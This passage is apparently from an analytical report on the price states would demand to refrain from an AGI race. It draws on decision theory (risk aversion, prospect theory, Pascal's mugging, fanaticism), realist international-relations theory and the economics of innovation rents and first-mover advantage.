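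Even if a state's goal is measurable, the answer depends on the choice of measure. O'Neill describes an investor who is risk-seeking about the interest rate on a ten-year investment but risk-averse about the final sum, although both attitudes describe the same decision. Forecasts about AGI can cause the same confusion because they are often given as growth rates. A state that is indifferent between 5% growth for certain and an even chance of 0% or 10% seems risk-neutral about growth, but it treats risks to its income 30 years later almost exactly as a state with logarithmic utility would.

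O'Neill offers two replacements. One compares how risk-averse two governments are. If both face the same choice, the more risk-averse one needs a higher chance of success before it will gamble. Diplomats could use this test without putting numbers on victory or defeat. It could show that Beijing was more risk-averse than Washington, but not that either was risk-averse in absolute terms.

The other replacement works for goals with several parts. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or neither, and another offers an even chance of getting only the car or only the boat. Both give a 50% chance of each item. Someone who prefers to be sure of getting one item is risk-averse, and someone who prefers all or nothing is risk-seeking. For a state, the two items might be wealth and a military lead. A government that thinks wealth is useless without the power to defend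 it will prefer all or nothing, and an offer of wealth alone will not tempt it much.

### Gains, losses and the point of comparison

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, replaces the single curve with one for gains and one for losses. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have or feel entitled to. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. People also tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain, and to gamble when they would otherwise face a loss. Political scientists have used the theory widely. *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (Berejikian 2002) applies it to deterrence, and *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (McDermott 2001) applies it to American foreign policy.

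For AGI, a state's reference point could matter more than the size of the prize. A government that takes its present position as normal would see AGI as a gain and might settle for a sure payment. A government that already thinks of technological leadership as its own would see restraint as a loss, and would race at odds it would otherwise refuse. A lagging state that regards its present rank as a temporary humiliation could do the same. Two states with equal incomes and equal chances of success could therefore require very different payments for restraint, and the way a deal described the status quo could change those amounts.

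The historical evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. O'Neill observes that leaders later regretted most of the gambles in these studies. Scholars discuss Kennedy's failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs but not his successful blockade of Cuba, though both were risky. Choosing the failures makes leaders look more reckless than they were. The theory also has the same measurement problem, since it too relies on the shape of a curve. O'Neill shows that a version built on combinations of items, such as the car and the boat, still predicts caution over gains and risk-taking over losses. This version avoids the measurement problem, but a negotiator still can't use it to find a particular government's reference point.

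### Enough security or as much power as possible

Whether gains level off also depends on what states want. Realist scholars of international relations agree that states must protect themselves because no world government will do it for them, but they disagree about how much power is enough.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states want above all to keep their position in the international system. In his view, power is a means to security, so past some point more of it adds little and may even do harm, since it can provoke other states to unite against its holder. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be sure how much power is enough, because they can't read each other's intentions or foresee the balance of power decades ahead. He concluded that the safest course is to gain as much power as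 possible, and ideally to become the only great power.

In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Charles Glaser allows for both states that only want security and "greedy" states, which would expand even if they were already safe. Rivals often can't tell which kind they face. A state that only wants security may accept restraint if it trusts its rival to hold back too, but a greedy state would still want compensation for what it could have taken.

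The value of power still has limits. Mearsheimer's state stops seeking more power once it dominates, because it has no one left to fear. If AGI brought a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, this state would care a great deal about having it and very little about whether its economy then grew a hundredfold or a millionfold. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think it plausible that power also has diminishing value for typical individuals. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Rulers are not typical individuals, however, and a desire for power may have helped them come to rule.

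For some aims, further gains don't lose value. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that a technologically mature civilisation could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars, enough to support roughly 10^35 human lives over the remaining life of the universe. A government that valued every additional life equally would value twice as many stars twice as much. No present government has published such a policy, but the example shows that extra wealth, which loses value when it makes a fixed population richer, need not do so when it makes the population larger.

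A state that wants to maximise its share of the world's power is a harder case. Its utility is bounded because that share can't exceed 100%, but the payment it would require for restraint may still be unbounded. Suppose that the leader and the laggard in the example care only about their shares of their joint income, which are now 75% and 25%. If they race, the laggard has a 10% chance of nearly everything, a 50% chance of about 1%, and a 40% chance that nobody wins and it keeps its 25%, which averages about 20%. Universal restraint would guarantee it 25%, so it would accept without payment and would even pay the leader up to 19. But the least the leader would accept is also 19. Because shares always add up to 100%, one state's gain is the other's loss, and the two have no reason to bargain unless racing has some further drawback, such as a risk of catastrophe.

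In a single-builder deal, the payment the laggard needs grows with the prize. If the leader is certain to succeed once it has no opponent, AGI adds 9,900 to its income, bringing it to 10,200, and the two states together have 10,300. Racing would give the laggard an average share of 20.2%, or 2,080 of that total, so it needs 1,980 on top of its own 100. If AGI is worth ten times as much, it needs almost 20,000. A payment that looks generous today would be tiny compared with the leader's economy after AGI. Even with bounded utility, the laggard refuses every fixed sum if it thinks the prize could be large enough, but it might accept a percentage.

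### The fear of being dominated

The most natural reply to diminishing value is that a state races because it expects to be at a rival's mercy if it stops, not because it wants a larger income. Compensation for restraint must then cover a loss as well as a forgone gain, and diminishing value makes losses matter more than gains of the same size.

The earlier laggard, with an income of 100 and a γ of 2, asked for 11 to abstain. Its price rises to 71 if abstaining would let the leader dominate it and cut its income to 40, while racing would keep it strong enough to avoid this even if it didn't win. Most of that price, 60, replaces the lost income. The price can't go above 111 even if domination would leave the state with nothing, and a leader with an income of 300 could pay that, but only barely.

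But money may not make up for domination, in which a state loses control of its territory, laws or political system. One way to allow for this is to subtract a separate amount of utility for domination, expressed as the fall in income from 100 that the state would consider equally bad. The table shows the resulting price when racing would protect the state completely.

| Domination is as bad as income falling to | Price, γ = 1 | Price, γ = 2 |
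|---|---|---|
| 100 (no loss) | 58 | 11 |
| 90 | 76 | 27 |
| 80 | 98 | 54 |
| 60 | 164 | 327 |
| 55 | 188 | 1,107 |
| 50 | 217 | No finite price |

The ceiling on utility, which made restraint cheap, can also make it impossible to buy, regardless of the size of the AGI prize. With a γ of 2, infinite wealth would add only as much utility for the state as losing half its income would take away. If domination is about that bad, no payment can offset it. The breaking point is a fall in income to about 53. With a γ of 3, a smaller fall, to about 72, is enough. A state with logarithmic utility always has a finite price here, because more money continues to add value.

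The result depends heavily on how well racing protects a state from domination. If a laggard has a 10% chance of winning and is dominated whenever it loses, racing lowers its chance of being dominated only from 100% to 90%. When γ is 2 and domination is as bad as losing half its income, the price is then 25, whereas no payment was enough when racing offered full protection. A state's estimate of this protection can therefore matter more than how much it fears domination. Governments have reason to overstate the protection because they have to justify the cost of racing to their own people.

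Anything that makes domination less likely after a deal also lowers the payment a state would need to accept it, and may lower it far more than extra cash would. It is a separate question whether guarantees or a say in the project could do this, and whether a state would believe them. If every state holds back, no rival gains the power to dominate, so the same laggard, facing a 90% chance of domination if the race continues, would give up as much as 44 of its income of 100 for a pause it trusted.

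## Should a small chance of an enormous gain set the price?

The laggard in the running example has a 10% chance of winning. But if the prize is large enough, a state with a one-in-a-million chance could use the same expected-value argument to demand as large a payment as a serious contender. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of reasoning through two thought experiments named after Blaise Pascal.

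### The wager and the mugging

In the 17th century, Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains that, in his argument, a believer gains an eternity of bliss if God exists and loses only some hours of prayer if not. Any chance of an infinite reward then outweighs any finite loss. The usual objection is that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own followers and eternal punishment to everyone else. All these rewards are infinite, so their expected values give no reason to pick one religion over another.

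*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite stake with a finite one. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. Even 3^^^3, a far smaller number, is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky argues that the probability of the threat being real is nowhere near as small as the number is large. A few symbols can name an enormous number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

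Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that calculated such probabilities literally and let them override everything else. The many-religions objection doesn't help such an AI much, because with finite stakes, rival possibilities cancel out only if they balance exactly, and the slightest imbalance would decide what the AI did. Yudkowsky would not pay the stranger, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

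Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay back far more the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at one in ten quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, so the expected return is 100 happy days for one. Pascal can find no mistake in the calculation and hands over the wallet.

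Suppose a state with an income of 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of being first to AGI, and believes that winning would bring it an income of a trillion. By expected value, it should ask for a million to abstain, 10,000 times its income. It would refuse an offer of half a million and almost certainly be left with 100.

The payer is in Pascal's position too. If the state's chance would pass to the leader, a leader that goes by expected value should think a million a fair price, even though its own income is only 300. Other states could then make the same demand. Buying out 150 of them would cost 150 million and raise the leader's chance of winning by 0.015 percentage points.

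A state that wants AGI differs from Pascal's mugger in that it may be honest about its beliefs, and its rivals may share them. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* offers a closer match. It replaces the mugger's claim of magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday actions might affect it. The payer can't dismiss this version by deciding that the other party is lying.

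### Ignoring very small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St Petersburg game, suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019) defends the same rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people who maximise expected utility when offered a tiny chance of an enormous gain will very probably end up poor for no good reason. Someone who could take the same long shot millions of times might expect to come out ahead, but Monton points out that people live only once. Similarly, a state can't run the AGI race a million times and receive the average payoff.

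Under this rule, a state with a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous gain has a price of zero if the threshold for ignoring chances is above one in a million. The rule runs into problems with chances near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

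| Exchanges accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 6,904 | 10^6,904 | 0.10003% |
| 6,905 | 10^6,905 | 0.09993% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10^21 |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 exchanges will almost certainly die that night, even though each exchange looks favorable. A person who ignores chances below one in a thousand and otherwise goes by expected value accepts the first 6,904 exchanges and refuses the next one. By then they have swapped a certain year of life for a 99.9% chance of immediate death, so the threshold has hardly protected them. Their refusal is also odd, because they now think that no number of extra years could make up for a fall in probability from 0.10003% to 0.09993%. They would even prefer a single day at the higher probability to 10^6,905 years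 at the lower one.

The same thing happens to a state with a threshold of one in a million and a prize of a trillion. If its chance is just above the threshold, its price is about a million. If a few engineers then emigrate and its chance falls just below, the price drops to zero. States could also get around a payer's threshold by working together. A payer could ignore ten separate states that each have a chance of one in five million, but if they ran a joint project with ten times the chance, they could ask for two million.

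A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. A state might have a 10% chance of winning but only a minute chance of winning any exact income, such as 14,212. Ignoring each improbable outcome would then mean ignoring the whole 10%. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the ranking, except to break ties. They still reject it, because the problem with the devil's tickets remains. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise version of the rule either recommends some equally extreme gambles or produces circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

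### Limiting value or belief

A ceiling on utility deals with the mugger without any threshold, because past some point extra happy days add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas use a coin toss to show a drawback. One gamble gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs the additional years, so the first gamble is better, a conclusion few people would agree with.

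With a ceiling, the value of an action can also depend on things it doesn't affect. If the world has already contained a great deal of happiness, perhaps in distant galaxies, its total value is near the limit and helping people today adds almost nothing. These are serious problems for a theory of how good the world is, but much less serious for a government thinking about its income. A government can reasonably value an extra billion less because its country is already rich.

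The remaining response is to believe a claim less as the claimed prize grows. Bostrom's Pascal did this when he doubted that the mugger had 20,000 livres. An encyclopedia entry, *Pascal's mugging*, traces a more general version to the economist Robin Hanson, who commented on Yudkowsky's post in October 2007. If one person can decide the fate of a million others, anyone who thinks they are that person should consider how much more likely they are to be one of the million. The more people a mugger claims he can harm, the less likely the victim is to be in a position to save them. A threat against ten times as many people would then be about a tenth as believable, so its expected harm would be no greater.

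Yudkowsky later objected that such a steep penalty can make a claim impossible to accept on any evidence. If the mugger tore open the sky to prove his powers, someone applying the penalty would still have to think he was lying. The penalty also has to be more than proportional to the size of the prize, because the average is still infinite when prizes ten times as large are exactly a tenth as likely.

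Hanson's reasoning doesn't fit the race to AGI very well. A passer-by is extremely unlikely to control the fate of 3^^^^3 people, but there are only about 200 states, and if anyone builds AGI, somebody has to be first. A larger prize doesn't reduce a state's chance of winning. The payer may still doubt that the prize is as large as the state claims, but that would lower its estimate of V without changing p.

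### The case for taking the gamble

Some philosophers think it can be right to choose a tiny chance of an enormous gain over a sure but modest one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that a chance of a large enough prize is better than any given modest good for certain, however small the chance. In one example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will definitely save one life or on research that has a minute chance of making it possible to create infinitely many happy lives in the far future. A fanatic prefers the research, even if the chance of success is one in 10^100.

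Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but argues that rejecting it leads to worse conclusions. One argument resembles the devil's tickets. If a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a series of such trades leads from a certain good to a minute chance of a vast one. Another argument assumes that multiplying everything at stake by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. Anyone who accepts this but rejects fanaticism must believe that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, a tiny benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson also adapts an objection that if the value of a gamble depends on how much value the world already contains, a donor might need to study the lives of the ancient Egyptians before choosing a charity.

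Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma covers all of these positions, and they consider none of them comfortable. They prove that every way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless ranking gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of something vast enough. A timid one sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny loss of probability. In a non-transitive ranking, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) similarly finds that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles, including that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

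Recklessness has its own problems. On modest assumptions, anyone who is reckless about finite gains must also prefer any chance of an infinite gain, however small, to a certain finite gain of any size. Another problem can arise when a government is unsure which theory of value to follow and averages several, weighting each by how plausible it finds it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory will dominate this average even if it gets only a little weight. For example, if one adviser in twenty thought the value of AGI had no ceiling, a cabinet could end up acting as if they all did.

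Wilkinson's defence matters less for compensation between states than it first seems to, because it is about moral value. Wilkinson accepts that the rule about multiplying the stakes fails for dollars or apples, since the first dollar can be worth more than the hundredth. He also concedes that Monton's point about living only once has some force when people choose for their own benefit. A state that wants AGI for its own income and safety is making that kind of choice, so it can reject fanaticism about money without answering most of Wilkinson's arguments. A government that wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would find fanaticism harder to reject.

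### Which states have small enough chances?

The EA Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, however likely the outcome. A mugging also needs a very small probability. The next table shows how much the probability matters in the running example, first for a state that decides by expected value and then for one with a γ of 2, whose utility has a ceiling.

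| Chance of winning | Expected value, win brings 10,000 | Expected value, win brings a trillion | γ = 2, win brings 10,000 | γ = 2, win brings a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,960 | 400 billion | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 990 | 100 billion | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One in a million | 0.01 | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A small chance doesn't produce an absurd price by itself. If winning brings 10,000, the state with a one-in-a-million chance asks for only 0.01. It would have to believe the prize was about 990 million to ask for 990, as the laggard with a 10% chance does. With a γ of 2, this state's price is a millionth of its income, however large the prize is. With the same γ, the state with a 40% chance asks for about two thirds of its income, so its claim doesn't depend on giving tiny probabilities full weight.

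The United States' and China's chances belong in the upper rows. Nobody would call it fanatical to care about a 10% or 40% chance. Their claims to large payments may fail for other reasons, but a payer can't dismiss them as Pascal's mugging.

Even a chance of one in a thousand isn't small enough for that. That is the chance of a fire in the earlier insurance example, and insuring a house is ordinary prudence. The comparison fits a state with no advanced AI developer, few chips and no realistic plan to get them. Such a state may have other things to bargain with. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the main maker of advanced chipmaking machines, and could ask to be paid for withholding them. That price would depend on what the machines are worth to others, not on the Dutch chance of building AGI. A poor country might also have a strong moral claim to some of the gains, but this isn't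 a price for its restraint, since it had little prospect of building AGI anyway.

Governments may find it hard to tell which row they are in. Wilkinson cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. An official who thinks this way could treat a 1% chance of winning as zero, or a one-in-a-million chance as a real prospect.

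The only part of the American and Chinese case that depends on tiny probabilities is the claim that no finite payment would be enough, which rests entirely on outcomes far out in the tail. In the earlier Pareto example, with a 10% chance of winning, a minimum win of 10,000 and a tail exponent of 1, the chance of an income above a trillion is one in a billion. The price is infinite if the state counts those outcomes and about 18,400 if it doesn't. The table below gives the price at each threshold, which is the combined probability of the best outcomes that the state ignores.

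| Threshold | Price, tail exponent 1 | Price, tail exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 4,600 | 99,000 |
| One in a million | 11,500 | 100 million |
| One in a billion | 18,400 | 100 billion |
| None | No finite price | No finite price |

A state can therefore be a serious contender for AGI and still be reasoning as in Pascal's wager, letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain decide the matter, when it says that no sum would be enough. If it ignores outcomes below some probability threshold, its price becomes finite, though perhaps more than anyone can pay. With the fatter tail, lowering that threshold a thousandfold raises the price about a thousandfold, and there is no obvious place to set the threshold.

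### Small chances in public policy

Governments have sometimes given small chances far more weight than an expected-value calculation would justify. In November 2001, American intelligence officials briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on contacts between Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney replied that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

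Expected value gives a 1% chance a hundredth of the weight of a certainty, while this doctrine gives it full weight. In the running example, that would raise the price for a state with a 1% chance from 99 to 9,900. Suskind connects the doctrine to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Their absence doesn't show that the rule was wrong, since most threats with a 1% chance of being real will turn out not to be. A bigger problem is that invading a country has its own risks, many of them more likely than 1%, and the rule gives no way to weigh them.

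Neil Manson made a similar criticism of some environmental arguments in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that his target was the "catastrophe principle", which demands precautions whenever an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, however weak the evidence. Manson replied that the precautions could cause a catastrophe too, an argument with the same form as the many-religions objection to Pascal's wager. The same reply applies equally to a state that says it must race because a rival might come to dominate it. Racing might itself provoke a war or lead to an AI that nobody can control, so a rule that treats every possible catastrophe as decisive would forbid both racing and stopping.

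The legal scholar Cass Sunstein likewise argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because both regulating and not regulating carry some risk. Defenders reply that the risks on the two sides are seldom equal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Most versions of the principle also apply only to serious threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that a threat must be realistic before precaution can take priority over possible gains. The version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration is weaker still. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, so governments can still weigh the costs of acting.

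A payer could borrow Gardiner's condition and ask a state to show a realistic route to AGI before its chance of winning counted towards its price. The United States and China could easily do so by pointing to the models their companies already sell, but a country with no large data centres and no AI developer of its own could not.

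## Does the first country to build AGI keep the gains?

Inventors of earlier technologies usually kept only a small part of the value they created. Most of it went to people who bought the product, copied it or supplied something it needed. If AGI followed the same pattern, a state that let someone else build it would give up much less income than the running example suggests, because the example mostly assumes that the builder keeps the gains. The state might still give up a great deal of power.

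### Why inventors keep so little

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described what they called general-purpose technologies, which many industries use, which keep improving for a long time, and which make further inventions easier in the industries that adopt them. Steam power, electricity and the internet all qualify. AGI would too, almost by definition, because every industry uses mental work and research consists largely of it.

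An inventor hopes to earn a rent, meaning income beyond what it would take to keep someone supplying a good. A singer who would perform for $1,000 but gets $100,000 earns a rent of $99,000, because nobody else has that voice. An inventor's rent lasts only until imitators can offer the same thing. Competition then lowers the price, and customers get the benefit. Suppliers can also take the rent if the invention is useless without something only they have.

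The British company EMI lost its rent in both ways. It launched the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. The economist David Teece explains in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* that competitors could copy the scanner's main features by taking one apart, despite EMI's patents. Hospitals also needed training and servicing for such a sophisticated machine, which General Electric and another competitor, Technicare, could already provide and EMI couldn't. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner in October 1979, the same year that the failing scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue.

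Teece calls assets such as servicing, factories and sales networks complementary assets. An inventor with a secret or an effective patent has time to build them. Without that protection, the profits tend to go to whoever already has those assets. IBM's first personal computer used ordinary parts, but it sold extremely well because IBM had a trusted name and access to shops, and outside programmers wrote software for it.

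Countries can lose out in the same way. The American company RCA did most of the work of developing colour television, but American manufacturers missed most of the profits because they weren't competitive at making the sets. Teece adds that the government of a country with the world's cheapest factories can obtain part of a foreign innovator's profits by restricting its access to those factories. China's government could try this if building robots for a foreign AGI required Chinese factories.

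General-purpose technologies are especially hard to profit from. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, writes that their pioneers typically get only a tiny fraction of the value. A technology with uses everywhere needs more plants and expertise than any one company has, and its customers know this when they negotiate. In 1959 the British glassmaker Pilkington introduced a process for making flat glass on a bath of molten metal. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%. Pilkington had strong patents but could not build plants worldwide, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues. AT&T licensed the transistor almost royalty-free, apparently because it expected to benefit as a large buyer of telephone equipment, and it missed the value of transistors in everything else.

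An AGI developer might escape part of Pilkington's problem. Copies of the AGI could do the designing, marketing and management that most inventors have to find elsewhere. They could not immediately replace mines, factories or power stations, so the owners of those could still bargain.

Teece's evidence comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, and in some of them the innovator kept its lead. Intel, for example, invented the microprocessor and still had a leading position more than 30 years later. Teece also concedes that the scarce asset that attracts the profits can be hard to identify and change over time, so the theory is better at explaining who profited than at predicting who will.

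### Measuring the inventor's portion

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus tried to measure how much of the value of new technology innovators keep across the whole economy. If they kept much of it, prices would fall more slowly than costs, and profits would be unusually high when productivity grew fast. Nordhaus looked for this pattern in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, but that this share shrinks by around a fifth every year, so they keep about 2.2% over the life of an innovation.

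This figure is less reliable than its precision suggests. It depends on what counts as a normal profit, and it leaves out innovators' salaries. Some productivity growth also comes from public science or better management, which nobody owns, so the fraction for a well-protected invention could be much higher. The data also end before today's largest technology companies reached their present size.

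For a bargain between states, the bigger difficulty is that Nordhaus measured what companies keep, while a country also includes their customers. British patients still had access to scanners after EMI stopped making them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if 2.2% of the gains from an American invention went to its inventor and the rest spread in proportion to output, about 27% would stay in the country. But the United States would get nearly 25% even if the inventor were foreign.

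### Do pioneers usually win?

Most of a 2.2% rent could still go to the first company in a market. Many business researchers once thought so, because surveys showed that pioneers had an average market share of about 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that these surveys covered only surviving companies. The main survey also let companies classify themselves, and 52% of them said they were pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used published records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories to identify the first company to sell each product.

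Almost half of the true pioneers failed. The companies that led their markets early on entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer and were much more successful in the long run. In mainframe computers, Remington Rand made the first sale in 1951, but IBM entered in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955.

The failure rate of pioneers is evidence against going first only if followers fail less often. In American industrial goods, 66% of pioneers survived for at least ten years, compared with 48% of the companies that followed soon after. The comparison also depends on how broadly one defines the product. Xerox was the pioneer of the photocopier but a late entrant to office copying. People could also disagree about which system was the first AGI.

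How well pioneers do also depends on the product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which uses data from 36 product categories, finds that pioneers do worse where customers care more about quality and where later entrants benefit more from newer technology ("vintage effects"). Both conditions fit AI quite well, since users care how capable a model is and a developer that starts later can use better chips and published methods. This evidence is weaker for an AGI that can improve itself, because its owner might keep getting the newest technology before anyone else.

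This evidence is also about companies rather than countries. Remington Rand and IBM were both American, so the United States kept its lead in computers when Remington Rand, the pioneer, lost to IBM.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries become the strongest economy more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the rest of their economy than by dominating the newest industries, which is the path a common theory emphasizes. He tests this on three industrial revolutions.

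In the first industrial revolution, Britain's advantage came less from its dominance in cotton than from the use of iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and was ahead in chemistry, but the United States became the largest industrial power. It had spread machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to use them. In the third, Japan overtook American companies in memory chips and consumer electronics during the 1980s, and many Americans expected its whole economy to overtake theirs. Japan never caught up, and Ding's explanation emphasizes that American businesses adopted computers much more widely.

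Three episodes can't settle the question, because the countries differed in many other ways. The United States had a growing population and abundant natural resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash. Ding's mechanism may also fit AGI less well, because it depends on the decades it takes to train people, and AGI might be able to teach people how to use it or do the work without them.

If Ding is right, a laggard could choose not to build AGI and still do well, as long as it had access to the leader's systems and used them widely. Under a deal, a state could then give up developing AGI but still use it. Xi's emphasis on applications would fit such a deal better than it would fit a race to be first.

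### Who profits from AI now

The lead in AI currently changes hands quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and the best score on it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That was five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. Eight days after its release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

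Chinese developers are some months behind the leaders, and they make many of their models open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked first among open-weight models in early December. A lead of a few months is worth something to a developer, but customers soon have a cheap alternative.

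So far, suppliers and users have done better than some developers. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, reported a profit of about $32 billion on revenue of $57 billion for a quarter a year earlier.

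The users' gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. It is harder to see because it isn't a payment. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it in 2025 by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to $97 billion a year for about 82 million regular users. The main developers' American revenue was about $7 billion in 2024. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the true surplus may be lower, but it would have to be far lower to fall below that revenue.

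AI companies that are losing money now could still earn rents later. OpenAI is spending heavily ahead of its revenue, and investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors evidently expect somebody to keep a large part of the gains. What OpenAI pays Nvidia stays in the United States, except for the part that goes on to the Taiwanese company that makes the chips and the Dutch company that makes the chipmaking machines.

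### Could one country outgrow the rest?

All of this evidence comes from technologies that people had to develop, copy and install, but AGI could do those jobs itself. If AI does AI research, the developer with the best AI also has the best researchers, so its lead could grow instead of shrinking as earlier leads did.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay from a research organisation, applies similar reasoning to whole economies. At present an economy can't use its output to make many more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. The essay illustrates this with the formula

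Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast.

In the running example, the leader starts with an income of 300 and the laggard with 100. In the next table, both follow this formula, and neither trades with or copies the other. The table covers the time up to the date when the formula gives the leader infinite output, which no real economy could reach.

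| Fraction of that time elapsed | Leader | Laggard | Leader's part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 50% | 600 | 120 | 83% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 143 | 95% |
| 99% | 30,000 | 149 | 99.5% |

The laggard grows by half, but its share becomes almost negligible. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the leader's share would have stayed at 75%. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

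Trade can make it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow more like one large economy. The United States has about 25% of world output, so the countries with the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise in US output relative to the rest of the world's would bring the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

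Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to work out for itself how to build advanced chipmaking machines. But if every country's output fell to a third of its previous level, their relative sizes would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would soon recover. A leader with more than half of world output could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

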